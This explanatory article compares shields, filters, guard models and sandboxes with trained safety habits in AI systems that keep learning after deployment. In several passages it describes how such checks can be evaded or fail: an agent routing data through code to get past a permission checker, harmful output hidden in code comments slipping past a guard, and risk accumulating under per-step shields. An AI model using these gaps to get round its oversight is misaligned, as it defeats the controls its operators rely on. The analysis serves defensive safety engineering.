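# External and trained safety constraints in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

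## What does it mean for a system to keep learning, and where can a safety constraint sit?

A safety constraint is a limit on what an AI system may do. For example, a chatbot should refuse to help with a weapon, and a robot should keep clear of people and stairs. Developers have two main ways to enforce such a limit. They can add an external constraint, which is a separate component around the system, such as a filter that stops a forbidden command before it reaches a robot's motors. They can also train the system until it tends to act safely by itself, which is called a trained constraint. Many developers do both.

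For a system that never changes after release, the choice between an external and a trained constraint is mostly about cost and reliability. If the system keeps learning, training on new material can also erase earlier abilities and habits, including the habit of acting safely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An external component avoids it as long as nobody retrains that component, but its rule may no longer fit as the world changes. There is little direct evidence on which kind of constraint lasts better. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) found only a small number of earlier studies of agents that must stay safe while learning one task after another. Few experiments of any kind directly compare an external constraint with a trained one.

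### Policies, rewards and costs

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels around an office building, learns new routes as departments move, and must not fall down the staircase on the third floor. At each moment it goes forward, turns or stops, based on its camera images and the information it has about its location. The policy is the learned part of the system that maps these observations to actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network. The network's weights, often millions or billions of adjustable numbers, determine its output, and learning usually means changing them.

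In reinforcement learning, the weights change in response to a reward, a number that scores each step. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of reaching state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*, and the reward *r*(*s*, *a*). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where the discount *γ* (0 ≤ *γ* < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

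If the designers simply subtract points for a fall, a fast enough shortcut along the edge of the stairs can still score higher than a safer route. Safe reinforcement learning therefore usually measures violations of the safety rule with a separate number, the cost, and limits its expected total. For the robot, the cost might be 1 whenever a wheel crosses the top step. Coursey and colleagues treat the limit as soft, meaning it must hold on average but not at every moment.

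A staircase seems to call for a stricter constraint. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) first marks some states as unsafe, such as lying at the bottom of the stairs. It then labels an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one available action is unsafe, and a policy is safe if it never ranks an unsafe action first in a safety-critical state. When the robot is one step from the stairs and facing them, "forward" is unsafe but "stop" is not. In the middle of a corridor no action is unsafe, so the robot may take any of them.

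The description so far assumes that the rules of the world are fixed. To allow for change, Coursey and colleagues let the transition probabilities, reward, cost and cost ceiling differ from one task to the next. Their motivating case is a Mars rover that meets unfamiliar terrain while its parts wear out. For the delivery robot, a wet floor changes how far it slides, and a new post room changes where the reward is. The policy must do as well as it can on the present task while losing no more than a small tolerance *ε* of the reward it once achieved on each earlier task. It must also keep costs under the ceiling on the present task and all earlier ones. For example, a robot that has spent a month on a floor without stairs must still handle stairs safely when it returns to a floor that has them.

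### How a released system changes

Most large language models do not learn from their users during conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer trains the model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. The developer may collect feedback and train a new version later, but that version is tested again. Users therefore get the model that was tested. If the weights change during use, the test report describes the model less and less accurately.

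Standards and laws already allow for systems that keep learning. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted in AKIT's Estonian glossary entry *continuous learning (1)*, defines continuous learning as incremental training during the operation phase of a system's life. The EU AI Act includes possible "adaptiveness after deployment" in its definition of an AI system. Neither definition specifies what changes in the system, and there are at least four possibilities.

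The most direct way for a system to keep learning is to update its weights from live feedback, as the code editor company Cursor does with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small chunks of text) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests, and releases the new version if it passes. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Each version is still frozen and tested before release, as in ordinary practice, but releasing several versions a day limits how thorough the tests can be. According to the paper, the tests are meant to catch significant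 regressions, so they need not check any particular safety rule.

Periodic retraining on data from use is slower and more common in industry. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance, across 25 product configurations and five years. New configurations kept arriving while old ones stayed in production, and there was too much sensor data to store in full and retrain on each time. Methods designed to learn new configurations without forgetting old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included plain further training and a separate model for each configuration. This shows why a company would want its models to keep learning, though the study was not a safety experiment.

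A third channel leaves the weights unchanged. Many language-model agents, which act through a series of steps such as browsing or running code, save notes about past tasks and read the relevant ones when a new task arrives. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this as *y* = *π*([*x*; *M*(*x*)]), where the same policy *π* produces output *y* from the task *x* and the retrieved notes *M*(*x*). The policy stays fixed, but its behavior can change greatly as the notes accumulate. In simulated household tasks, the attack success rate on harmful instructions for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 21.2% without notes to 29.0% with them, although all the notes came from harmless tasks.

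Finally, the tools and workflow around the policy can change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into model, memory, tools and workflow, and treats each as a separate pathway of change. Some agents write small programs and reuse them later, or fetch tools from public code repositories. Others change the order in which they plan, act and check. The delivery robot might install a new route planner and start arriving at the third-floor landing from a direction it had never practised.

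Researchers disagree about whether all four count as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats continual learning in language models as managing context, the text that the model reads. Subramani and Arike, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, list what counts as continual learning among the underexplored questions.

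The narrow definition leaves out too much for safety purposes, because the GPT-4o agent became less safe without any change to its weights. The definition does still reflect a real difference in how easily a change can be reversed. In that agent, the trained constraint was presumably intact and the notes outweighed it, so deleting the notes should restore the old behaviour. A weight update can't be undone as easily unless the operator has kept the old weights.

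### Inside or outside, hand-written or learned

Where a constraint operates is a separate question from whether a person wrote it or a training process produced it. The difference between external and trained constraints is therefore not simply the difference between a fixed rule and an imprecise learned behavior. The robot's staircase rule could take several forms.

| | Hand-written | Learned |
|---|---|---|
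| **Outside the policy** | A map of forbidden floor squares, used to strike "forward" from the list of options | A separate network that recognises stair edges in the camera image and cuts the motors |
| **Inside the policy** | Almost nothing, since nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand | A habit of steering away from stairs, acquired in simulation |

The confusing case is a learned component outside the policy. In language-model systems, this is usually a guard model, a trained classifier that screens inputs, outputs or tool calls. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that developers traditionally build such a classifier by labelling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under written rules. The classifier has to infer the rules from the labels because it is never given them directly, and developers have to retrain it if the rules change.

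OpenAI's newer guard models take written rules as input at run time, together with the text to judge. (OpenAI calls these rules a "policy", which is unrelated to a policy in reinforcement learning.) A developer can revise the rules without retraining the model, but the model's ability to apply them still comes from training. OpenAI trained an earlier internal tool by rewarding agreement with human experts' judgments. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform models that take the rules as input. Written rules and learned behavior are also combined inside the reinforcement-learning policy. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on safety rules written by people, but the weights contain whatever the models learned from that text.

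The two distinctions matter separately once learning continues. A guard model keeps its behaviour while the policy changes because the policy's updates do not change the guard's weights. If the operator also retrains the guard on fresh data, the guard can forget like any other network. Even an untouched guard can fail on inputs unlike its training examples, and a policy that keeps changing may well produce more of those. The hand-drawn map has neither weakness, but it covers only the stairs that somebody drew on it.

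Some designs are close to the boundary between external and trained constraints. The safeguards in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* include a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the company's model Claude, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it writes. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the whole arrangement adds only about 1% more computation. The probe counts as external because it does not choose Claude's words. But it was trained on the activations of one particular set of weights, and an update to those weights could shift the patterns it relies on. It is therefore probably more vulnerable to further learning by the model than a guard that reads only text.

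### Limits on the update itself

Developers can also use an update constraint, which limits the changes to the policy that may take effect rather than the individual actions the policy may choose. For example, the robot could learn from each day's deliveries but run on the new weights only after they pass an overnight staircase test. Cursor's tests before each release are an informal update constraint.

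*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict definition of a safe update. It uses a score for the behaviour that has to survive, such as the error rate on an old task, where lower is better, and a ceiling *δ* on that score. An update procedure is *δ*-safe if the expected score after the update stays at or below *δ* for every possible new dataset, including one picked by an adversary. The definition doesn't require success on the new task, so a procedure that never changes the model satisfies it if the model's score was at or below *δ* to begin with. The difficulty is to find a safe procedure that also leaves room to learn.

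Anisimov and colleagues sort existing methods by where they enforce safety. A shield works on actions, using a model of the environment to compute which ones keep a safety rule satisfiable. Elastic weight consolidation and their own method both work on weights. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes during training to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but a strong enough reward can override the penalty.

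European law has a rough counterpart. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 128* (2024), changes in a system that keeps learning after release should not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original conformity assessment covered them. A change that fails either condition may require a new assessment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a more measurable limit on how far a deployed model may drift from its tested state before it must be re-evaluated, but nobody has yet worked out in detail how to measure that drift.

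### Two ways for a constraint to degrade

Suppose the robot falls down a staircase. It may have lost the constraint because months of learning on other floors weakened its habit of avoiding stair edges, even though the rule still fitted the building. Or the constraint may have been out of date because builders had opened a second staircase, and the robot rolled down it while correctly following its old map. More training on the old rule would help prevent the first kind of fall but not the second.

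To detect a loss, testers hold the rule and the test fixed and repeat the test as the system changes. As two language models trained themselves for 200 steps, Shao and colleagues measured the share of safe responses to a fixed set of harmful requests every 10 steps. Zhao and colleagues re-tested their household agents every 20 steps. Testing only before and after would show a change, but not whether it was sudden or gradual.

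The measures that Coursey and colleagues use for simulated robots don't directly show whether a robot has forgotten a safety constraint. Their forgetting score, *r*_final − *r*_immediate, is the reward at the end of the previous visit to a task minus the reward on first returning to it. Because it measures reward (or, for a robot arm, success at the task), a robot could score well even if it had forgotten the constraint entirely. Their total cost, which is all the violations recorded during training on a task divided by the number of visits to it, does measure safety. But it combines violations made before the robot learned the constraint with those made after forgetting it. Subtracting the cost at the end of the previous visit from the cost on first returning would isolate a lost constraint more directly.

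An external filter complicates the measurement further. Anisimov and colleagues point out that a shield may hide that a policy has forgotten safe behaviour, since it overrides each unsafe action before an accident can happen. Besides counting falls, testers therefore need to know how often the filter stepped in, or how the policy behaves in a simulator with the filter switched off.

Repeating a fixed test cannot reveal that a rule is out of date, because the test is out of date too. Detecting this requires counting violations of the rule as written separately from actual harm. If a robot falls while recorded violations stay at zero, the rule no longer covers the danger. If it still stops at a staircase that builders have since walled off, the rule is also out of date, but the problem is less serious. Most experiments are not set up to detect either problem. In the running-robot benchmarks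 of Coursey and colleagues, simulated robots lose and regain whole limbs, but their speed limits stay fixed, at 3.2096 metres per second for the two-legged robot. Such a test can show that a policy has stopped following its constraint, but not whether the speed limit is still right for a robot with a missing leg.

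## How do shields, action masks and filters work, and what do they guarantee while the policy changes?

A shield gives the strongest guarantee of any external constraint. If its model of the environment is right, the system never breaks its safety rule, whatever the policy does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard construction for learning systems. Engineers supply a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, and an algorithm works out which actions are safe in each situation.

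### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres as their running example. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn a pattern that saves energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The first step is to write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). "The tank never runs dry" becomes G(level > 0). Part of the valve rule becomes G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), which means a valve that has just closed must stay closed for two more steps. Standard algorithms translate such formulas into a safety automaton, a finite set of states with a table that gives the next state for each observation and action. The automaton enters an error state when the system breaks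 the rule. The other states serve as memory, for example of how long ago the valve closed. For the delivery robot, "never be on the stairs" needs no memory, so the automaton needs only one ordinary state and one error state.

This only works for rules whose violations show up after a finite time. It doesn't work for "the robot eventually delivers every parcel", because at any moment the robot could still deliver any remaining parcels later.

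The second step is to build an abstract model of the environment, which describes what can happen but not how likely it is. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out of the tank, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, or none if it is closed. The model leaves out energy use, which the controller has to learn. The model can be very coarse, but it must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real tank might do.

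Next, the algorithm combines the automaton and the model into a game. Each game state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the model permits, then the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the automaton reaches its error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case. The game for the tank has 602 states.

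The fourth step finds the winning region *W*, the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm starts with all the safe states. It deletes any state where some observation would leave the controller without an action that leads to a remaining state, and repeats until there is nothing more to delete. This lets a shield act before a rule is broken. For example, a car heading for a cliff is outside *W* as soon as it can no longer brake in time.

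Finally, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game inside *W*. In game state *g* after observation *l*, these are {*a* : *δ*(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*}, where *δ* gives the next game state. In the tank example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds. During that time, up to 6 litres may flow in and none may flow out, so the level could rise above 99 litres, which is an overflow in the model.

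Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if no later actions could then guarantee avoiding a violation in every environment that fits the model. In one of their experiments, a simulated car learning to drive around a block never hit a wall with a shield, but was still hitting walls at the end of training without one.

### Before the policy or after it

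A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. Software usually implements this as an action mask, a row of yes-or-no values that removes the forbidden actions before the policy picks one. Shield synthesis is one way to decide which actions a mask should block. An engineer can also write the mask by hand, but if it only removes moves that lead straight onto the stairs, it fails when the robot is going too fast to stop.

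A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the policy choose an action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The policy can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. A post-shield works even with a finished policy that was never designed for a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several possible replacements: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the policy rates highest. The paper also points out that a pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts masks, while a post-shield works with any algorithm but can bias what the policy learns from the corrected steps.

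### Projection and backup controllers

A motor accepts a continuous range of speeds, so a shield can't list every safe command. Engineers often use projection instead, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function *h* of the system's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. The filter allows only commands *u* for which *h* shrinks no faster than *αh* per second, where *α* is a constant that the engineer picks. Among these, it selects the one that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_policy‖², the squared distance from the policy's command.

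For the delivery robot, *h* could be the distance to the top step minus a margin of 20 centimetres. If the robot drives straight at the stairs, *h* shrinks at the robot's speed, so the condition becomes speed ≤ *αh*. With *α* = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second when it is a metre from the margin, and up to 0.1 when it is 10 centimetres away. If the policy outputs 0.8 metres per second at half a metre, the filter sends 0.5 to the motors. The robot slows down as it gets closer and never crosses the margin, provided the motors respond as modelled.

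Such filters can create unintended stable resting points, where the robot might stop permanently in front of an obstacle. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites several studies of this problem. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) benchmarks projection alongside masking and replacement.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes the Simplex design, which pairs an advanced controller, here the policy, with a simpler base controller that engineers have verified. The base controller is guaranteed to keep the system safe within a certain region, and a switch gives it full control as soon as the next state would fall outside that region. The robot's base controller might simply brake. If braking reduces speed by 0.5 metres per second every second, a robot moving at 1 metre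 per second needs a metre to stop, so the switch has to act before the stairs are closer than that. Engineers only have to verify the brakes and the switch, but Simplex imposes a particular action where a shield would let the policy pick any safe one.

Google used a similar arrangement in its data centres, with limits based on engineers' knowledge of the cooling plant rather than a formal proof. In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that controlled the cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best settings within limits the operators had defined. The local control system checked those settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators could take over at any time, and the plant could fall back on rule-based control. Energy savings rose from about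 12% to about 30% over the first months as the system gathered more data.

### Why a change in the policy does not break the guarantee

The proof for a shield goes one step at a time. Suppose the game is in the winning region. Whatever the environment does next, at least one action keeps the game in the region, and the shield only lets such actions through. The game is therefore still in the region at the next step, and the same argument applies to every step after that. Because the argument doesn't depend on the policy's weights, an operator can retrain the policy, swap it for another or replace it with random choices, and the system will still follow the rule, though it may do its job badly.

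The proof does depend on several other things:

- The rule has to cover the harm. A shield that keeps the robot off the stairs does nothing to stop it from running into a visitor.
- The model has to include everything the environment can do. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, an event that the model rules out counts as a win for the controller, so from then on the shield guarantees nothing. This is how a changing building can defeat a shield.
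- The shield needs correct information. If the robot's position estimate is off by half a metre, the shield checks the wrong state.
- The system has to start inside the winning region. No shield can save a robot that starts up while it is already sliding.
- Every action has to pass through the shield, and the motors have to carry out the approved action.
- The available actions have to be the ones in the model. A stronger motor changes what "forward" does.
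- The check has to finish in time. Könighofer and colleagues compute their shields while the system runs, because a table of every state and action would be too large. They can't guarantee a maximum computing time, so their agent needs a safe way to wait.
- The learning process must not be able to alter the shield.

If the rule allows some risk, the probabilities in the model also have to be right, and the guarantee itself becomes harder to state.

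### Allowing some risk

An exact shield blocks every action that could lead to unavoidable harm, however unlikely. On a slippery floor that might rule out almost every move. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use a model with probabilities. They define the risk of an action as the chance of eventual harm if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

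risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *V*_min(*s′*)

The sum runs over all possible next states *s′*, and *V*_min(*s′*) is the lowest achievable probability of harm from *s′*. The shield of Jansen and colleagues allows an action if *δ* times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest available action. With *δ* = 1 it allows only the safest actions, with *δ* = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and with *δ* = 0 it blocks nothing. Other shields, including that of Pranger and Könighofer, use a fixed risk threshold and allow only the least risky actions if none is below it.

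Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the learner won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the shield only raised the share from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts in the largest maze, the learner never won with or without it. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was not far enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

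Risk can also accumulate over many permitted steps, a problem that a longer horizon would not solve. Suppose each step the delivery robot takes along the edge of the staircase carries a 0.001 chance of a fall, and the shield allows any step with a risk of up to 0.005. The shield then allows every step along the edge. But if a shortcut takes 50 such steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, almost ten times the threshold. If each step carried the full 0.005 risk that the shield permits, the chance would be about 22%.

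The flaw is the assumption that the system will behave as safely as possible after the present step. The robot could turn away from the edge after one step, but nothing makes it do so. Jansen and colleagues warned in their original paper that a series of bad choices could still break the rule with high probability. The flaw matters more for a system that keeps learning, because the policy can learn the shortcut during an update and raise the total risk from almost nothing to 4.9% without a single blocked action.

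*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an additive variant of the per-step shield failed badly. In a power-management task with a risk limit of 1%, a greedy agent without a shield reached a bad state with probability 47.9%. The shield blocked almost none of the agent's actions and left that probability unchanged.

They also prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy alone, the two properties that make exact shields attractive. Their example translates to an extreme case for the robot. A lift takes it to the east or west landing with equal probability. Each landing has a shortcut that always ends in a fall, and the rule allows a 50% chance of falling. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts is within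 the limit, but a policy that takes both always falls. When the robot heads for the shortcut at one landing, the shield has no information about what it would have done at the other. Blocking the shortcut at either landing interferes with an acceptable policy, but allowing it at both lets through the policy that always falls.

Heck and colleagues settle for shields that are always safe and become more permissive over time. Their shield starts out allowing only the safest actions. It then adds choices from logs of past behaviour, one at a time, and keeps each addition only if the worst policy it would allow meets the overall risk limit. In the power-management task, this cut the greedy agent's risk to 1.0% while allowing 79.2% of its actions, slightly more than the 77.1% that an exact shield allowed. In a drone-delivery task with a 20% risk limit, their shield allowed 65.6% of actions, compared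 with 20.7% for the exact shield. The shield can also add choices from live use, but only between episodes. If it expands during an episode, the combined behaviour can be unsafe even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

### Spending a risk budget

Another approach fixes the total risk in advance and divides it among the steps. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) give each step *t* a budget *ε*_t, and the budgets add up to at most *ε*. An action passes if taking it and then following a trained backup policy leads to harm with a probability below *ε*_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts. They prove that the total probability of harm then stays within *ε* for any task policy, so the guarantee still doesn't depend on the policy's weights. The proof requires a backup policy that is safe enough from every starting state and a reliable way to check the risk of each action.

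If the robot has a total risk budget of 1% for a 50-step trip, an even split allows 0.0002 per step, and the shield now rejects the edge step because its risk is 0.001. Goodall and Belardinelli consider an even split too cautious in most cases. They prefer keeping a running balance and subtracting only the immediate risk of each step. The robot could then take ten edge steps, with a combined risk just under 1%, before having to keep away from the stairs.

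A budget still has to cover a set period. For a system that never stops, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest a budget for each step that shrinks with the square of time, *ε*_t = 6*ε*/((*t* + 1)²π²), so that the budgets add up to exactly *ε*. By the fiftieth step, the budget is below a four-thousandth of the total, so a robot that runs for years would soon have to avoid practically all risk. An operator can instead renew the budget for each trip, but the risk then accumulates across trips. If the risk of a fall is 1% per trip, the chance of at least one fall in 100 trips is 63%.

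All of this assumes known probabilities. One mode of Goodall and Belardinelli's method estimates them from experience instead. The guarantee then requires enough visits to every combination of state and action, including the dangerous ones, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error. This makes the guarantee depend indirectly on the policy again, because the policy affects which combinations the system visits.

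*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier data or a simulator to estimate a range for each probability, and its shield assumes the worst value in that range. Suppose the robot slipped 10 times in 10,000 edge steps. The best estimate of the slip probability is 0.001, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. At the upper end, the robot has an 8.6% chance of a fall in 50 steps. The guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence, and the shield becomes less restrictive as more data narrows the ranges. In the paper's experiments, shields that relied on single best estimates could violate the safety limit.

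Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under the worst-case probabilities. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because the two shields receive different information. In the newer design, the agent must also declare with each action how it divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. In the lift example, the robot would have to commit its budget to one landing before it knew where it would arrive. This gives the policy a more complicated set of choices to learn. PROBSHIELD, an earlier shield that also divides risk among the next states, earned lower rewards than Goodall and Belardinelli's method in all four of their test environments.

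### The MiniGridSafe experiments

Pranger and Könighofer compared learners with and without a shield in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. The software generates the shield's model directly from the environment, so the two match. The learners used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the shielded runs used a version of it that accepts action masks. Each result is an average over five runs.

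In the first world, the agent has to cross slippery tiles next to lava. On a tilted tile, it slips north or south, depending on the tilt, with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer tested risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. With either threshold, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

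An opponent patrols the second world. The agent loses 1 if the opponent catches it and 0.01 for every step it takes. Here the shield used a threshold of zero and assumed that the opponent would make the worst possible moves for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the opponent effectively and kept getting caught. The paper plots the violations as curves without stating totals, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

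These experiments come close to a direct comparison of the two kinds of constraint, because the penalty for lava gave the unshielded agent a reason to learn safe habits. The shield worked while the policy changed a lot, from random moves to competent ones. But the worlds never changed, and the shield had a perfect model of them. The unshielded agent was also still learning its safe habits, so the results don't show how well an established habit would have lasted through further training.

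### Language models

Developers put similar components around language models, but few of them come with anything like a shield's proof.

| Component | Closest equivalent for the robot | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Screening delivery orders before the robot receives them | Measured error rates |
| Output classifier | A post-shield | Measured error rates |
| Permission rule for tool calls | An action mask or a post-shield | A proof is possible for the rule as written |
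| Sandbox | A locked door in front of the stairs | A proof of isolation is possible but rare |

A classifier can't offer a shield's guarantee because nobody can write the automaton that guarantee requires. There is no formula for "this answer helps someone build a weapon", and no finite model of everything users might type. Developers can only measure how often the classifier is wrong on test examples. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, documents known limitations of the mitigations its members use or study, including those applied to the model and to the system around it.

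Permission rules are much closer to shields. An agent that uses software tools makes separate calls, such as "read file" or "send email", and an ordinary program can check each one. "After reading a customer file, never email an outside address" is a safety rule that a small automaton can enforce by tracking whether the agent has read such a file. If every call goes through the checker and the labels on files and addresses are right, the rule holds for any model with any weights.

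However, the rule only checks which calls the agent makes, not what those calls do. If the agent may also run code, it can write a script that sends the same data over the network, and the checker will allow it because "run code" is a permitted call. A sandbox prevents this by limiting what the code can reach. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for research workloads that run code written by a model. OpenAI has also changed its network boundaries so that one compromised workload can't reach the internet or internal networks by itself.

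The same overhaul added classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anomalies to automated investigators. Like Anthropic's probe, these classifiers depend on the model's weights, whereas the network boundary doesn't if the engineers have configured it correctly.

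## Can an external constraint go out of date?

An external constraint can stop protecting a system even if nobody changes the constraint. A shield's rule and model stay the same while the policy learns. But the shield's guarantee also depends on the building, the robot's hardware and the tools the robot can reach, all of which can change. The failure is easy to miss because an outdated shield keeps allowing and blocking the same actions as before.

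### When the world changes

The delivery robot's shield computes a 0.001 risk of a fall for each step along the edge of the staircase, and it allows any step with a risk of up to 0.005. After a year the wheels have worn smooth, and the true risk is 0.01 per step. The shield still computes 0.001 and allows every step along the edge, although with an accurate model it would block them all. The chance of at least one fall on the 50-step shortcut has risen from 4.9% to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%.

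A budget for the total risk fails in the same way if the shield subtracts the wrong amount for each step. Under Goodall and Belardinelli's running balance, the robot could take ten edge steps for a total risk of just under 1%. On worn wheels, the same ten steps carry a total risk of 9.6%.

An exact shield doesn't depend on probabilities, so slips can become ten times as common without weakening it. It fails when something happens that its model rules out. The model of the water tank allows an inflow of at most 2 litres per second, so the shield lets the controller open the valve at up to 93 litres. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, up to 9 litres can flow in before the valve may close again, so the 100-litre tank can overflow.

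One response is to monitor the assumptions. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses specifications with two parts: assumptions about the environment, and guarantees that hold as long as the assumptions do. A checker compares every observed event with the assumptions and raises a flag when one fails. The system then weakens the assumptions or the guarantees in the specification and computes a new shield. For the tank, the repaired shield would forbid opening the valve above 90 litres. But the repair can come too late, because the old guarantees may already have lapsed when the checker raises the flag.

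Such a checker would detect the new pump during its first second at full flow, but it would probably miss the worn wheels. The model already allows for slips, so no single slip contradicts it. Only a count over many steps would show that slips had become more frequent.

### Situations the rule never covered

A policy that keeps learning can also reach situations that nobody considered when they wrote the rule, even if the world stays the same. The delivery robot might find a quicker route across the loading dock. If its map of forbidden squares marks the staircase but not the edge of the dock, the robot can drive off the edge without breaking any rule.

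The effect of an outdated constraint depends largely on how it handles unfamiliar cases. Suppose a software agent installs a tool that didn't exist when an engineer wrote the permission rules. If the rules list forbidden calls, the agent can use the new tool freely, whereas a list of permitted calls blocks the tool until someone has reviewed it. Listing permitted calls is safer but gives up some of the benefit of an agent that can extend itself.

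If the new tool can be any program, no automatic review can block every dangerous tool while allowing every safe one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this for any non-trivial class of dangerous behaviour. Such a review would have to decide whether an arbitrary program belongs to the dangerous class, which no algorithm can do. A finite blacklist can't even block every dangerous program, because infinitely many programs share any given dangerous behaviour.

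The result still allows a guardrail that blocks all dangerous programs and some harmless ones. Blocking all code is the extreme case. A sandbox avoids the problem because it doesn't need to predict what a program will do.

For robots, the missing case is often an obstacle nobody knew about. A standard shield has to be computed from scratch when the safety rule changes, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) warns that the delay could be fatal. The paper instead proposes preparing in advance for a family of rules, such as every possible arrangement of obstacles on a floor. A fast procedure then adapts the shield as the robot discovers which rule applies. The experiments use a robot navigating unknown territory. The method covers only rules in the prepared family, and the robot's sensors still have to detect the obstacle in time.

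### Guard models and unfamiliar text

A guard model can go out of date even though it has no explicit list of covered cases. Its accuracy is an average over the texts it screens, and an update to the policy can change the mix of those texts. Suppose a guard catches 95% of harmful answers in ordinary prose and 60% of those hidden in code comments. If 2% of the policy's harmful answers are hidden in comments, the guard catches 94.3% overall. If an update raises that share to 40%, the guard catches only 81%, although its weights have not changed. A test on the old mix of answers would still give 94.3%.

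The developer can retrain the guard on code comments, but the guard may then lose some of its accuracy on prose. If accuracy rises to 90% on comments and falls to 88% on prose, the guard catches 88.8% of the new mix, up from 81%. But if a later update brings back the original mix, the retrained guard catches only about 88% of it, while the original guard would have caught 94.3%. The developer would have to test comments and prose separately to see the loss.

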